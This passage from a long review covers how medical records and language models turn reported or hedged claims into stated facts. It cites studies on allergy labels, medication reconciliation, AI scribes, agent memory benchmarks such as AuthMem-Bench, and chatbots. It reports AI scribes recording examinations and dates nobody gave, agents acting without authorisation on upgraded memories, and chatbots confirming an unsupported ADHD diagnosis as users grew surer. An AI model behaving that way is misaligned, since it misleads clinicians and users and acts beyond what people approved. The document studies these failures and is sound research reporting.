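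Restoring a removed allergy label is sometimes right. *PEN-DEL*, a project with hospitalised older adults, removed 24 labels, but one patient developed chest tightness and then an extensive itchy rash about a week later. The team restored the label, added a description of the reaction, which many older entries lack, and told the patient's family doctor and pharmacy.

### Medication reconciliation

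When a patient enters hospital, someone has to find out which medicines the patient takes at home. *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies* (Hammad, Khaled and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Within 24 hours of admission, a pharmacist draws up a "best possible medication history" from at least two sources, such as the patient and a pharmacy's dispensing records. The pharmacist then compares it with what the hospital doctors have ordered. Staff may repeat the comparison when the patient changes wards or goes home.

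A difference between the lists isn't necessarily a mistake, as a doctor may have stopped a drug on purpose. A perfectly reconciled list can still contain a harmful prescription. *Evaluation of the Effect of a Safe Medication Strategy* also distinguishes reconciliation from medication review, which checks whether the patient should be taking each drug at all.

In any verification, the second source should not derive from the first. Dispensing records are fairly independent of the patient's account, but they show only that the patient collected a medicine, not that the patient took it.

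Reconciliation probably makes medication lists more accurate. In *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, a controlled but non-randomised study, 65.7% of patients with reconciliation still had at least one discrepancy at discharge, compared with 79.8% of those without. After adjustment, the difference was about 10 percentage points. Readmissions did not change. There is less evidence from randomised trials. *Impact of pharmacist-supported transition of care services*, a review of research in the Middle East and North Africa, found two trials that counted unintended discrepancies. Only one compared its two groups directly, and it found no significant difference.

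The same review pooled two other trials of preventable harm from medicines, with 801 patients. The odds of such harm were 66% lower with the pharmacists' help, but the confidence interval for that reduction runs from 6% to 87%, and the two trials' results differed considerably. Patients also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced the problems they reported.

The largest recent trial found no clear benefit. Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization*, randomised 6,478 hospital stays at two US medical centres. The patients were 55 or older and took many medicines or particularly risky ones. Pharmacists were supposed to review the intervention group's medicines, reconcile the list again at discharge, explain it to the patient and phone afterwards. Within 30 days, 25.6% of this group had made an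 unplanned return to a hospital, compared with 26.4% of the usual-care group. The true effect could be anything from a 3.5 percentage point reduction to a 1.7 point increase.

However, usual care in this trial already included reconciliation. The hospitals aimed to reconcile everyone's medicines at admission, and did so for roughly three quarters of patients in both groups. About 30% of the usual-care group also had their list reconciled at discharge. The trial shows that adding more pharmacist care to an already good service makes little difference to how often patients return, but it is much weaker evidence about hospitals that don't check the list at all.

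The intervention did seem to help patients who scored poorly on a test of how well they understood and took their medicines. Among these patients, 18.3% of the intervention group returned to the same hospital system, compared with 28.8% of the usual-care group. Pevnick and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, but pharmacists scored more patients in the intervention group, often later in their stay, so the low scorers in the two groups may have differed.

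Pevnick and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It pooled trials with 9,561 patients and found that medication review in hospital probably reduces readmissions by about 7%. An effect that small would have been hard to detect in the Pevnick trial. The finding also mainly supports reviewing patients' drugs, which could reduce readmissions without making a hospital's medication lists any more accurate.

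### Asking the patient again

A clinician can sometimes correct an allergy label just by asking the patient what happened. A patient whose record says "penicillin allergy" may explain that the drug upset her stomach, which is a side effect. In the studies that Nürnberg and colleagues reviewed, staff removed 67% of labels based on the patient's history alone, without giving any penicillin. At the veterans' hospital, 26 of the 53 removals needed only an interview.

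The interview can show that the original claim was never about an allergic reaction, and that somebody lost this detail when they shortened the claim to one word. But it doesn't verify that the patient can tolerate penicillin, because the evidence still comes from the person who made the claim. These studies count removed labels, so the 67% doesn't show how often the interviewers were right.

For diagnoses, the evidence is more indirect. In the simulated heart attack, students who asked what the pain felt like were more likely to reject the family doctor's wrong diagnosis. But the researchers did not assign anyone to ask, so the result may reflect better students asking more questions. The patients and clinicians in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* recommend verifying past history before writing it down again, but the study did not test this advice.

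### Time-outs, checklists and training

A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a doctor asks what else the illness could be and which facts don't fit. Most of the support for it seems to be expert opinion. *Diagnostic Errors*, an experiment with trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, found no benefit from two similar ideas. Trainees given 30 minutes for a set of written cases made no fewer errors than those given 15, and trainees with checklists of possible diagnoses did no better than those without. The test of extra time was weak because the 30-minute group used only 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 in the 15-minute group.

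Another approach is to train clinicians to notice their biases, such as anchoring on a colleague's diagnosis. But people can know about a problem and still not act on it. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice*, a qualitative study linked to the ALABAMA trial, found that family doctors knew the risks of wrong allergy labels but rarely challenged them. They worried about harming a patient and about their professional standing. Once the trial gave them a protocol and a test result, they could remove the label without relying on their own judgement alone.

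Awareness alone achieved little in the usual-care group, where two labels were removed among 446 people. Medication reconciliation follows a similar pattern. In *A stepped wedge randomised controlled trial assessing the efficacy and patient acceptability*, rural Australian hospitals gained access to remote pharmacists. The share of patients whose medicines somebody reconciled at admission rose from 44% to 85%, but the adjusted odds that a physician did it hardly changed, so the improvement came from giving the job to someone other than physicians.

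These studies are reasonable evidence for changing the task but weaker evidence against training, since none of them compared the two directly. Changing the task does not always work either, as the checklist results show. This may be because an allergy test or a second medicine list gives the clinician new information, while a pause or a checklist only prompts another look at the same facts. If so, a time-out might help more when the doctor uses it to ask the patient another question.

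### The case for and against a copying ban

The argument for banning copying is that a doctor who has to write a new note can't carry forward last week's examination by accident. Some hospitals already restrict copying. According to *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, doctors at NYU Langone, a large New York health system, could not copy forward whole inpatient notes in the record system. That study was about new note templates and did not measure the effect of the restriction.

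Corby and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of a copying restriction elsewhere. The share of copied text fell at first, rose again and then drifted down. More copying was also associated with more readmissions for the same disease within 14 days. That could mean copying harms patients, but very ill people may have long stays, with many repetitive notes, and return more often whatever their doctors write.

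The main argument against a ban is that it would make information harder to find. Steinkamp and colleagues base this warning on a comparison of note types, most of which either repeated a lot of text or scattered the facts widely. Progress notes repeated a lot but kept the relevant facts together, while notes of telephone calls repeated little but scattered the facts.

The warning is a prediction based on how notes differ today rather than a result from a hospital that banned copying. It is still a good reason to give doctors another way to keep old information in view before banning copying. Steinkamp and colleagues propose a shared document that the whole team edits, with a version history that preserves earlier text. Few hospitals have adopted such systems. Two private companies are listed among the authors' affiliations, so the authors may have had a commercial interest in replacing the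 current design.

Corby and colleagues think removing the copy function is unworkable because clinicians rely on it so heavily. Their interviewees may also have been thinking about removal, since their institution was discussing a ban at the time.

### Letting patients read their notes

About a fifth of patients who read their notes in the large US survey reported a mistake, so patients can find errors, but it is less certain whether the notes then get corrected. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* compared cancer clinicians' notes before and after patients could read them. Afterwards, clinicians made about one fewer addition for every ten initial notes and did not change how often they added to progress notes. If patients were prompting many corrections, additions might have increased, although clinicians could also have been writing more carefully from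 the start. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate.

Patients can spot some errors more easily than clinicians can. The man whose record listed his wife's hysterectomy could have recognized the mistake immediately. According to PSNet, the error stayed in his record for several years, until he asked for a copy before moving away and a physician new to the practice looked through the file.

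### Marking copied text

The best-known recommendations on copying come from a partnership led by ECRI, a US patient safety organisation. Tsou and colleagues report that the partnership wants record systems to make copied text easy to identify and to show its source. It also wants hospitals to train staff and monitor their copying. CRICO, the malpractice insurer, recommends showing the date of the original text. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, advises hospitals in *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* to review every case of suspected misuse or error.

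These bodies based their advice on studies of the problem and on reported incidents, not on trials of the solution. Some of it looks likely to help. If the podiatrist's note had shown that "walks regularly" was five years old, he might have asked his patient about her balance. But if half of a note were copied, half of its text would be marked, and doctors might soon stop noticing the marks. The clinicians whom Corby and colleagues interviewed suggested italics, quotation marks with the original author's name, and pop-up alerts. A researcher could compare these fairly easily by planting outdated statements in test records and counting how many each group of doctors caught.

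### Correcting the record without erasing it

A clinician who finds a mistake in a signed note normally writes an addendum, a dated and signed addition that leaves the original legible. On paper, the clinician draws a single line through the wrong words and adds the date and their initials. The original matters because other people may have acted on it. If a doctor chose a second-choice antibiotic because of an allergy label, a later reader needs to see the label was there at the time.

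This is a professional convention that exists mostly for accountability. An addendum doesn't correct copies of the mistake in other notes, and Steinkamp and colleagues complain that clinicians have no way to mark those copies as wrong.

The ALABAMA trial dealt with part of this problem by having family doctors mark the allergy entry itself as an error, so a doctor writing a prescription did not have to find a correction elsewhere in the record. Marking the entry switched off the prescribing alerts but left the old entry in the audit trail. HL7's "refuted" would have been more precise than "error", because many of these patients probably did have a rash or feel sick after taking penicillin. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* calls for a standard set of codes for assessing, testing and removing allergy labels, which would let the next hospital see that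 somebody had tested the patient and not just that the allergy had disappeared.

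## How do language models turn a reported claim into a stated fact?

Language models usually turn a reported claim into a stated fact when they reword or shorten a text. They keep the claim but leave out who made it, how sure that person was, or when it was true. They can also put a patient's account under the wrong heading or add a precise date that nobody gave. In one large test of AI memory, models stated as fact 17.8% of the claims that a user had neither made nor approved. They dropped most of the rest. When the researchers made them keep the claims, the figure rose to 55.8%.

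### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Most were recordings of role-play, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. Language models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each finding. The panel upheld 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these.

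Several groups of findings were unsupported upgrades:

| Typical case | What the note recorded | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient described symptoms by telephone | The results of a physical examination | 42 | 10 |
| A clinician planned a test | A test already done | 32 | 11 |
| A clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions | 14 | 4 |
| A patient gave a temperature taken at home | A measurement by the clinician | 13 | 4 |

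These counts include repeats, because several searches could find the same error. The 42 findings about examinations come from roughly 13 distinct errors.

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, a temperature that the patient had taken at home appeared among the observed vital signs as 13.7 °C, which is implausible because a patient that cold would be unconscious. In both notes, a reported claim became a finding when it was moved from the Subjective section to the Objective section. Apart from the implausible temperature, a later doctor would have no reason to suspect this.

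Doctors make similar errors without AI. Observers in Berdahl's study could not confirm almost half of the examinations that emergency doctors had documented. Fox and colleagues did not compare the scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote, so their study can't show which are worse.

The 31.3% also depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. Fox and colleagues told the panel to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to. They repeated the review for 115 of the notes, using one of the same models but telling it to accept findings more leniently, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

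The strict instruction probably led the panel to miss many upgrades. The panel upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of the 552 suspected cases in which a scribe had written a plan or possibility as done or definite. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but they have to judge how firmly a note should have stated a possibility. Two clinicians reviewed 13 of the more important suspected errors the panel had rejected, of various kinds, and thought all 13 were real. They also agreed with nearly all the upheld findings they checked, so the strict count seems to contain few false alarms.

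A scribe can also attach a true statement to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. This resembles the case of the man whose record listed his wife's hysterectomy, but here the software made the mistake while drafting a note from a conversation with several people in the room.

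### Less copying and more reasoning

AI scribes may reduce copied text in medical notes. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 US emergency departments, 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of other notes. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the two groups of visits may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not measure accuracy, omissions or invented content.

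Even if the scribe caused the whole difference, notes with less copied text wouldn't necessarily contain fewer claims rewritten as facts, since copying at least preserves words such as "possibly".

Reasoning for longer before writing may not help a model preserve such details. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B each turn 326 doctor-patient dialogues into SOAP notes, with reasoning on and off. Two language models graded the notes from 1 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness and safety. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.4's average grade by 0.8 points from one grader and 1.1 from the other. The other two models' notes changed much less on automatic measures of similarity to a reference note.

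This is a reason not to assume that reasoning helps, but it is not evidence that reasoning causes upgrades. Faisal scored whole notes and did not count how often a statement lost its source or moved from Subjective to Objective.

### What clinicians change in the drafts

Clinicians' edits offer indirect evidence that AI drafts sound too certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from University of California clinics, looking for hedging terms such as "may" or "likely" in the passages clinicians had rewritten. In 4,803 of 62,811 note sections, clinicians added hedging to passages that had none. In 3,135 sections, they removed all the hedging. The most common single substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

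The increase in hedging may have other explanations, though. The rewritten passages were longer on average than the originals, and the list of hedging terms included common words such as "or" and "if", so some of the increase may reflect the extra words. Clinicians may also add hedges to protect themselves legally, or to record doubts they never said aloud and the scribe therefore couldn't have preserved.

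The clinician was in the room and reads the draft before signing it, whereas an agent's memory entries are usually stored without anyone checking them.

### Rewording one sentence

Models often change how certain a text sounds even when they only have to reword one sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five models on scientific findings and on 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained wording that marks certainty or its source. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

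*δ* = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(original text)

A positive *δ* means the model raised the certainty. The researchers could not measure *c* directly, so they asked another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which of the two texts sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original.

The models changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences they paraphrased. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist noted extra space behind the breastbone and suggested chronic lung disease as one possible explanation. Qwen3, one of the smaller models, paraphrased this as if the disease were the established cause.

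The effect grew when a model paraphrased its own paraphrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical examples after one round and 40% after five. Research on diagnostic momentum still lacks a similar experiment that follows the same statement through several handovers without adding evidence. The paraphrasing test measures wording rather than belief, but a later agent may have only the wording. Memory products can also rewrite an entry several times as they merge in new conversations.

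People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 mini's judgements against those of 129 people, whose agreement with each other was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical participant did, so the overall tendency is believable, but any single small shift in certainty is open to dispute.

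Models also tend to broaden research conclusions when they summarise them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that summaries by six of ten models were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain generalised conclusions. The three Claude models in the study showed no significant difference.

It is unclear whether making a model's output less random would reduce these problems. In the study of research summaries, the least random setting made generalised conclusions 76% less likely, but Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often when they always chose the most probable next word. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

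### Why compression removes the source

A memory product has to shorten text as well as reword it, because longer inputs cost more to process. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, a later paper than the one about Alice's promotion, points out that researchers judge compression methods by whether the model still gives the right answer, how quickly it does so and how much text it needs. Consider two invented memory entries:

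> A user mentioned this morning that Alice was probably promoted to admin.
>
> Alice is an admin.

If the test question is "What is Alice's role?", both entries give the answer "admin", and the second is a third as long. By these measures, the second entry is better. The words it leaves out matter only if someone later asks how the agent knows or whether the promotion is still in force.

Kwon tested the memory product mem0 on ten hedged, second-hand remarks. It stored memories from eight of them, and Kwon's checking software flagged five of the eight. mem0 turned the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a memory that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". It dropped the words "Rumor has it" and added a date, so the entry looks as if it came from a personnel record. The AI scribes also added dates. One patient's pain had "started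 yesterday", and the note gave its start as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026".

### How often the source is what goes wrong

Kwon also examined what had gone wrong in memories that would mislead a later reader. Of the 20 from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other limit on the claim, compared with only two of the 29 (7%) from business emails. Most of the other email errors were inventions or unjustified inferences. For example, one memory read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the sender had only asked the two of them whether the logistics department could build a report.

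These percentages are shares of the bad memories, not of all memories, so they don't measure how often a memory product makes an unsupported upgrade. Kwon wrote the hearsay conversations for the study and was the only judge of the memories. When he judged 40 of the email memories a second time, he gave the same answer for 28. The difference between 55% and 7% is too large to be due to chance alone, but the exact figures aren't a reliable guide to other kinds of text.

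The comparison suggests that a developer should look at an agent's own conversations before choosing a remedy. Better attribution wouldn't have prevented the error about Lynn and Steve, because nobody had made the claim.

Upgrades are also hard to detect automatically. Kwon's software compares each memory with its source, mainly by looking for words on a list. In text that other researchers had annotated, it found 94% of explicit negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Hedges are harder to list because English has many more ways to express doubt than to say "not". Adding words to the list helped only a little, and the software still missed phrases such as "my sense is".

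A language model may miss upgrades for a different reason. Kwon asked two Claude models whether each of 44 memories would mislead a reader. Haiku 4.5 caught six of the 20 misleading ones and Sonnet 5 caught ten. To explain why they passed the others, the models wrote that the memory preserved the "core fact". Those memories did preserve it, but they were still misleading. Kwon acknowledges that a more specific question might have worked better.

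### The same claim from two different sources

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better-controlled test, called AuthMem-Bench, in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They started with 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and telephone services, and inserted the same claim into each one in two ways. In one version, the user says "My home city is Asterhaven". In the other, the assistant looks up a cancellation policy, and the result also includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven, which the user never confirms.

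The two conversations are otherwise identical, so any difference between the resulting memories comes from the source.

Zhan and colleagues did this for seven kinds of upgrade, which gave 350 pairs. These included third-party reports that might become facts about the user, suggestions by the assistant that might become the user's decisions, and procedures in outside documents that might become standing rules. Seven models then wrote memories from every conversation, using seven different prompts. Five of the prompts came from existing memory products, but the researchers adapted them to a common format, so the results don't measure the products themselves.

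Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the memories with the original claim. For the versions in which the user had not made or approved the claim, it judged whether the claim was missing, present with its source or some other qualification, or present as an unqualified fact, preference, decision or rule. The last outcome counted as an upgrade.

Models upgraded at least one claim in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and prompt. On average, they upgraded 17.8% of the unapproved claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and dropped 74.0%. The one combination without an upgrade, GPT-5.5 with a prompt based on an older mem0 prompt, dropped all 350 claims.

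### Why a low rate can mislead

A model can't turn a reported claim into a stated fact if it doesn't store the claim, so a system that stores few claims can look safe. The table shows this for each prompt, averaged over the seven models. The last column is calculated from Zhan and colleagues' counts.

| Prompt | Unapproved claims kept | Unapproved claims upgraded | Upgraded share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
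| Mem0 classic | 8.0% | 7.6% | 95% |
| LangMem | 33.9% | 16.0% | 47% |
| Mem0-inspired | 17.1% | 16.4% | 96% |
| Mem0 additive | 34.2% | 17.1% | 50% |
| Letta | 30.2% | 22.0% | 73% |
| Minimal | 25.3% | 21.6% | 85% |
| Graphiti | 33.2% | 24.0% | 72% |
| All seven | 26.0% | 17.8% | 68% |

Models using the Mem0 classic prompt upgraded 95% of the unapproved claims they kept. The prompt looks safest in the third column because they kept so few. The LangMem and Mem0-inspired prompts have almost the same overall rate, but the claims that models kept were twice as likely to lose their source with the Mem0-inspired prompt.

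The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The LangMem prompt tells the model to "caveat uncertain, reported, hypothetical, or suppositional information". The Mem0-inspired prompt calls for concise declarative sentences and tells the model not to "add provenance metadata", so a model that follows it will drop the source.

The models kept 61.5% of the claims when the user had made them, compared with 26.0% when the user hadn't. So the source affected what they stored, even though they often left it out of what they wrote. Some prompts encouraged this preference for the user's claims by asking mainly for facts about the user.

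Dropping a doubtful claim may be harmless in customer service but can be dangerous elsewhere. If a daughter says that her father once reacted badly to penicillin, the next doctor needs to know, even though her father has never confirmed it.

### Making the models keep the claim

To separate forgetting from upgrading, Zhan and colleagues marked the key claim in each conversation and told the models to store it. They based this test on the Minimal prompt, which gives no instructions about sources.

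| Instruction | Unapproved claims kept | Unapproved claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Store the marked claim | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Store it and preserve source, uncertainty and endorsement | 82.5% | 9.9% |

Marking the claim more than doubled the number of upgrades, but only because the models kept more claims. They upgraded about 67% of the claims they kept, compared with 85% under the ordinary Minimal prompt.

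The instruction to preserve the source worked much better with some models than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average upgrade rate with the seven ordinary prompts (30.4%). When it had to keep the marked claim, it upgraded the claim 56.3% of the time, and adding the instruction cut this to 0.6%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the same instruction reduced the rate only from 54.6% to 29.7%.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. That seems right for GPT-5.4 mini, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently preserve a source when the instructions were explicit enough. With the short instruction in the LangMem prompt, Gemini still upgraded 104 of the 182 unapproved claims it kept.

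The 9.9% may be optimistic for ordinary use, because the mark showed the model which claim to be careful with. In a real conversation, nobody knows in advance which remark an agent will rely on months later.

### From stored memory to action

Zhan and colleagues next tested whether an upgraded memory leads to an unauthorised action. They gave the seven models a memory such as "The user's home city is Asterhaven", then a request that left out the city. If the user had never confirmed the city, the model was supposed to ask before using it.

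The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of these cases. When the user had stated the claim, they took the same action, which was then correct, in 49.4%. The rates had to be close because the memory and the request were identical in both versions, so no model could have told them apart. The 50.3% therefore shows how readily the models acted on an unqualified memory, not how often deployed agents take unauthorised actions.

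Restoring the source in words, as in "A third-party report says...", reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a correct authority label to the stripped memory reduced them to 5.8% and slightly increased correct actions. But part of the labels' advantage may have come from the prompts, because only the prompts with labels explained what each label allowed the agent to do.

The last test covered the whole process, from conversation to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max read the original conversation and identified the message each memory came from. Software then labeled the source of that message as the user, the assistant or a tool, and stored the label with the memory.

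The agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 of the 350 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them, so the labels did not make it less useful.

This is a strong result for one combination of models, which the researchers chose using some of the same conversations. In the 70 cases they held back, forbidden actions fell from ten to none. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The labels also couldn't recover what the agent had failed to store, including 94 of the 350 claims the user made directly.

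The method needs the original conversation. If a product has stored only "The user's home city is Asterhaven" and discarded the rest, no labelling model can identify the sentence's source. Qwen3.7-Max could identify the source because it read the conversation before the agent used the memory.

### Permission to act is different from truth

AuthMem-Bench measures whether an agent has permission to act on a claim. Zhan and colleagues state that their labels are "not a ranking of truth, confidence, or general usefulness". The third-party report about Asterhaven may be correct, and a user may give the wrong city by mistake. The agent should still ask the user before changing their profile based on the report, because that decision is theirs.

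The benchmark therefore labels the user's statements "Authorized", the assistant's statements "Attested" and tool results "Unendorsed". This makes sense for preferences and decisions, because a calendar can show that Tuesday is free but not that the user wants a meeting then.

The same order would be wrong for Alice. A user's remark that she is an admin would get the highest label and a lookup in the staff directory the lowest, although the directory is better evidence of her role. Zhan and colleagues allow for this by letting each organisation set its own label policy, and they mention giving trusted tools their own label. But even a suitable policy would record only which sources an agent may act on, not whether anyone had checked that Alice is still an admin.

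## Do AI agents act differently when a memory is marked as unverified?

AI agents act differently when a memory is marked as unverified, but the effect depends heavily on the model and on how the memory is marked. In one set of tests, writing "probably" into the memory sharply reduced wrong decisions, while naming the source made almost no difference to most models. A separate "unverified" tag worked well for some models and not at all for others. Agents did best when they could check a second source, or when each memory had a label and they had a rule for what that label allowed.

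### An outdated promotion

These tests come from Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence*, the paper about Alice, who lost her admin role in a session the agent never saw. Kwon put four such cases through each of two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and both stored the promotion as a plain fact every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided on four access requests per case. It could grant each request, deny it or escalate it to a human, and the stored memory was its only evidence of Alice's role.

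The model wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0's memory and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's. According to Kwon, it granted every request that exceeded Alice's real role. If so, the remaining four or five were requests that a viewer is allowed to make, and the rates were below 100% because of the mix of requests rather than any caution by the model.

When somebody mentioned the revocation later in the same session, both products updated the memory and the model made no wrong grants.

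### Confident wording and named sources

The stored entry about Alice had lost both its source and the casual tone of the original remark. To find out which loss mattered, Kwon left out the memory products and gave five models the same false claim in different wordings. Each model decided on 72 requests per wording, and the table shows how often each one wrongly granted access.

| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
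|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
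| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% again depends on the mix of requests. When the memory was stated confidently, the models approved every request within an admin's rights and refused only those that needed the higher role of owner.

Naming a user as the source clearly changed only Haiku 4.5's behavior. All five models accepted a false attribution to the company's official records. They had no way to detect that the attribution was invented, but this means that anyone who can write to the memory can also make up a source.

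Most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement, although it is also a hedge. Kwon read the reasons three models gave for granting access based on a claim marked "reportedly". In 18 of 19 cases, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that the evidence was weak but granted access anyway. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the weakness. So a model may ignore a hedge, or may recognize it and still treat the evidence as sufficient.

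The effect of "probably" was also weaker in a second task, in which an agent approved expenses using a memory that overstated the budget. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 38% of expenses when the memory stated the figure flatly and 33% when "probably around" came before the figure. The word made no difference for GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

All the claims in this comparison were false, so it can't show whether hedged wording makes a model more accurate or only more cautious. An agent that escalates whenever it reads "probably" will also delay people whose promotions are real. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often hedged claims are wrong.

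Kwon's preferred remedy is to keep the doubt when the memory is first written. An instruction to preserve hedges and attributions cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Memories of confident, accurate statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them correctly.

Kwon worked alone and used invented scenarios, running most of them with randomness switched off. The percentages therefore describe those scenarios and aren't estimates for agents in general use. The models are also older than today's strongest, though Kwon did run the wording test on GPT-5.4. It wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the memory was worded as hearsay, so newer models may be more careful.

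### Newer tests of hearsay

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that models still give hearsay a lot of weight. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement was before and after they read one new sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that".

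The test covered 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. New information moved the models' estimates by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction. The phrase "someone said" reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the set-ups and made no clear difference in the other two.

A small discount may be reasonable, because most of what people say about a nearby festival is true. Jhang had no human answers for comparison and does not claim that the models moved too far. The study also measured stated probabilities, and an agent might still ask for confirmation before acting on a claim it considers likely.

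The other study has a clearer standard for how a model should respond. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options and saw the choice of a "predictor" with a stated accuracy. A model should ignore a predictor that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, and avoid the choice of one that is never right. The paper reports that both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. The models were therefore told exactly how unreliable the source was but did not use that information properly.

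### When the user grows more certain

A claim can also become more confident without any rewriting when the person making it becomes surer. In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing 24 scenarios in which adults ask whether they have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They submitted the scenarios to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance.

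Each scenario began with a short complaint, such as putting off boring tasks, and continued in two versions. In one, the user added facts a clinician would want, such as details about childhood or problems at work, which could point towards or away from ADHD. In the other, the user reported a positive online screening test, then identified with ADHD content online, became more certain and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis. Two raters judged whether each reply expressed more certainty than the information supported.

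| User's message | Failures as evidence grew | Failures as conviction grew |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Second | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Third | 9.0% | 20.1% |
| Fourth | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Fifth | 11.8% | 38.2% |

The rise began well before the fifth message, when the user asked for confirmation. Across all five messages in the conviction version, ChatGPT failed in 15.0% of replies, Gemini in 20.8% and Doubao in 30.8%.

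A positive screening test is weak evidence of ADHD. The researchers cite figures suggesting that only 12% to 22% of adults who screen positive have it. Apart from the test result, the later messages only repeated the first person's claim more firmly. The chatbots' replies followed the user's confidence much as the Basel students followed the family doctor's wrong diagnosis.

The repetition or length of those messages, as well as their certainty, may have caused the change. Every scenario used the same four follow-up messages, and by the end the conviction version was over 50% longer and mentioned ADHD about six times as often.

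The ratings for the fifth message also seem inconsistent. Raters judged that 48 of 144 replies confirmed the diagnosis without support, but also that about 120 handled the request for confirmation appropriately. At least 24 replies must have received both ratings. The upward trend is probably real, but the 38.2% should be treated as approximate.

Qin and colleagues switched off the chatbots' memory, started a new chat for each message, and supplied only what the user had written so far, so their study doesn't test stored memories. An agent with memory could do worse if it saved one of its own overconfident replies and later read it as a diagnosis.

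### A tag, an instruction and a second source

Kwon compared two ways of warning an agent about a memory. The first was a passive tag noting that nobody had verified the entry. The second was a statement that the entry was unreliable, with an instruction to escalate any decision that depended on it. The table gives the results for access requests, first with a false memory and then with a correct one.

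| Model | Wrong grants, no warning | Wrong grants, tag | Wrong grants, instruction | Needless escalations, tag | Needless escalations, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
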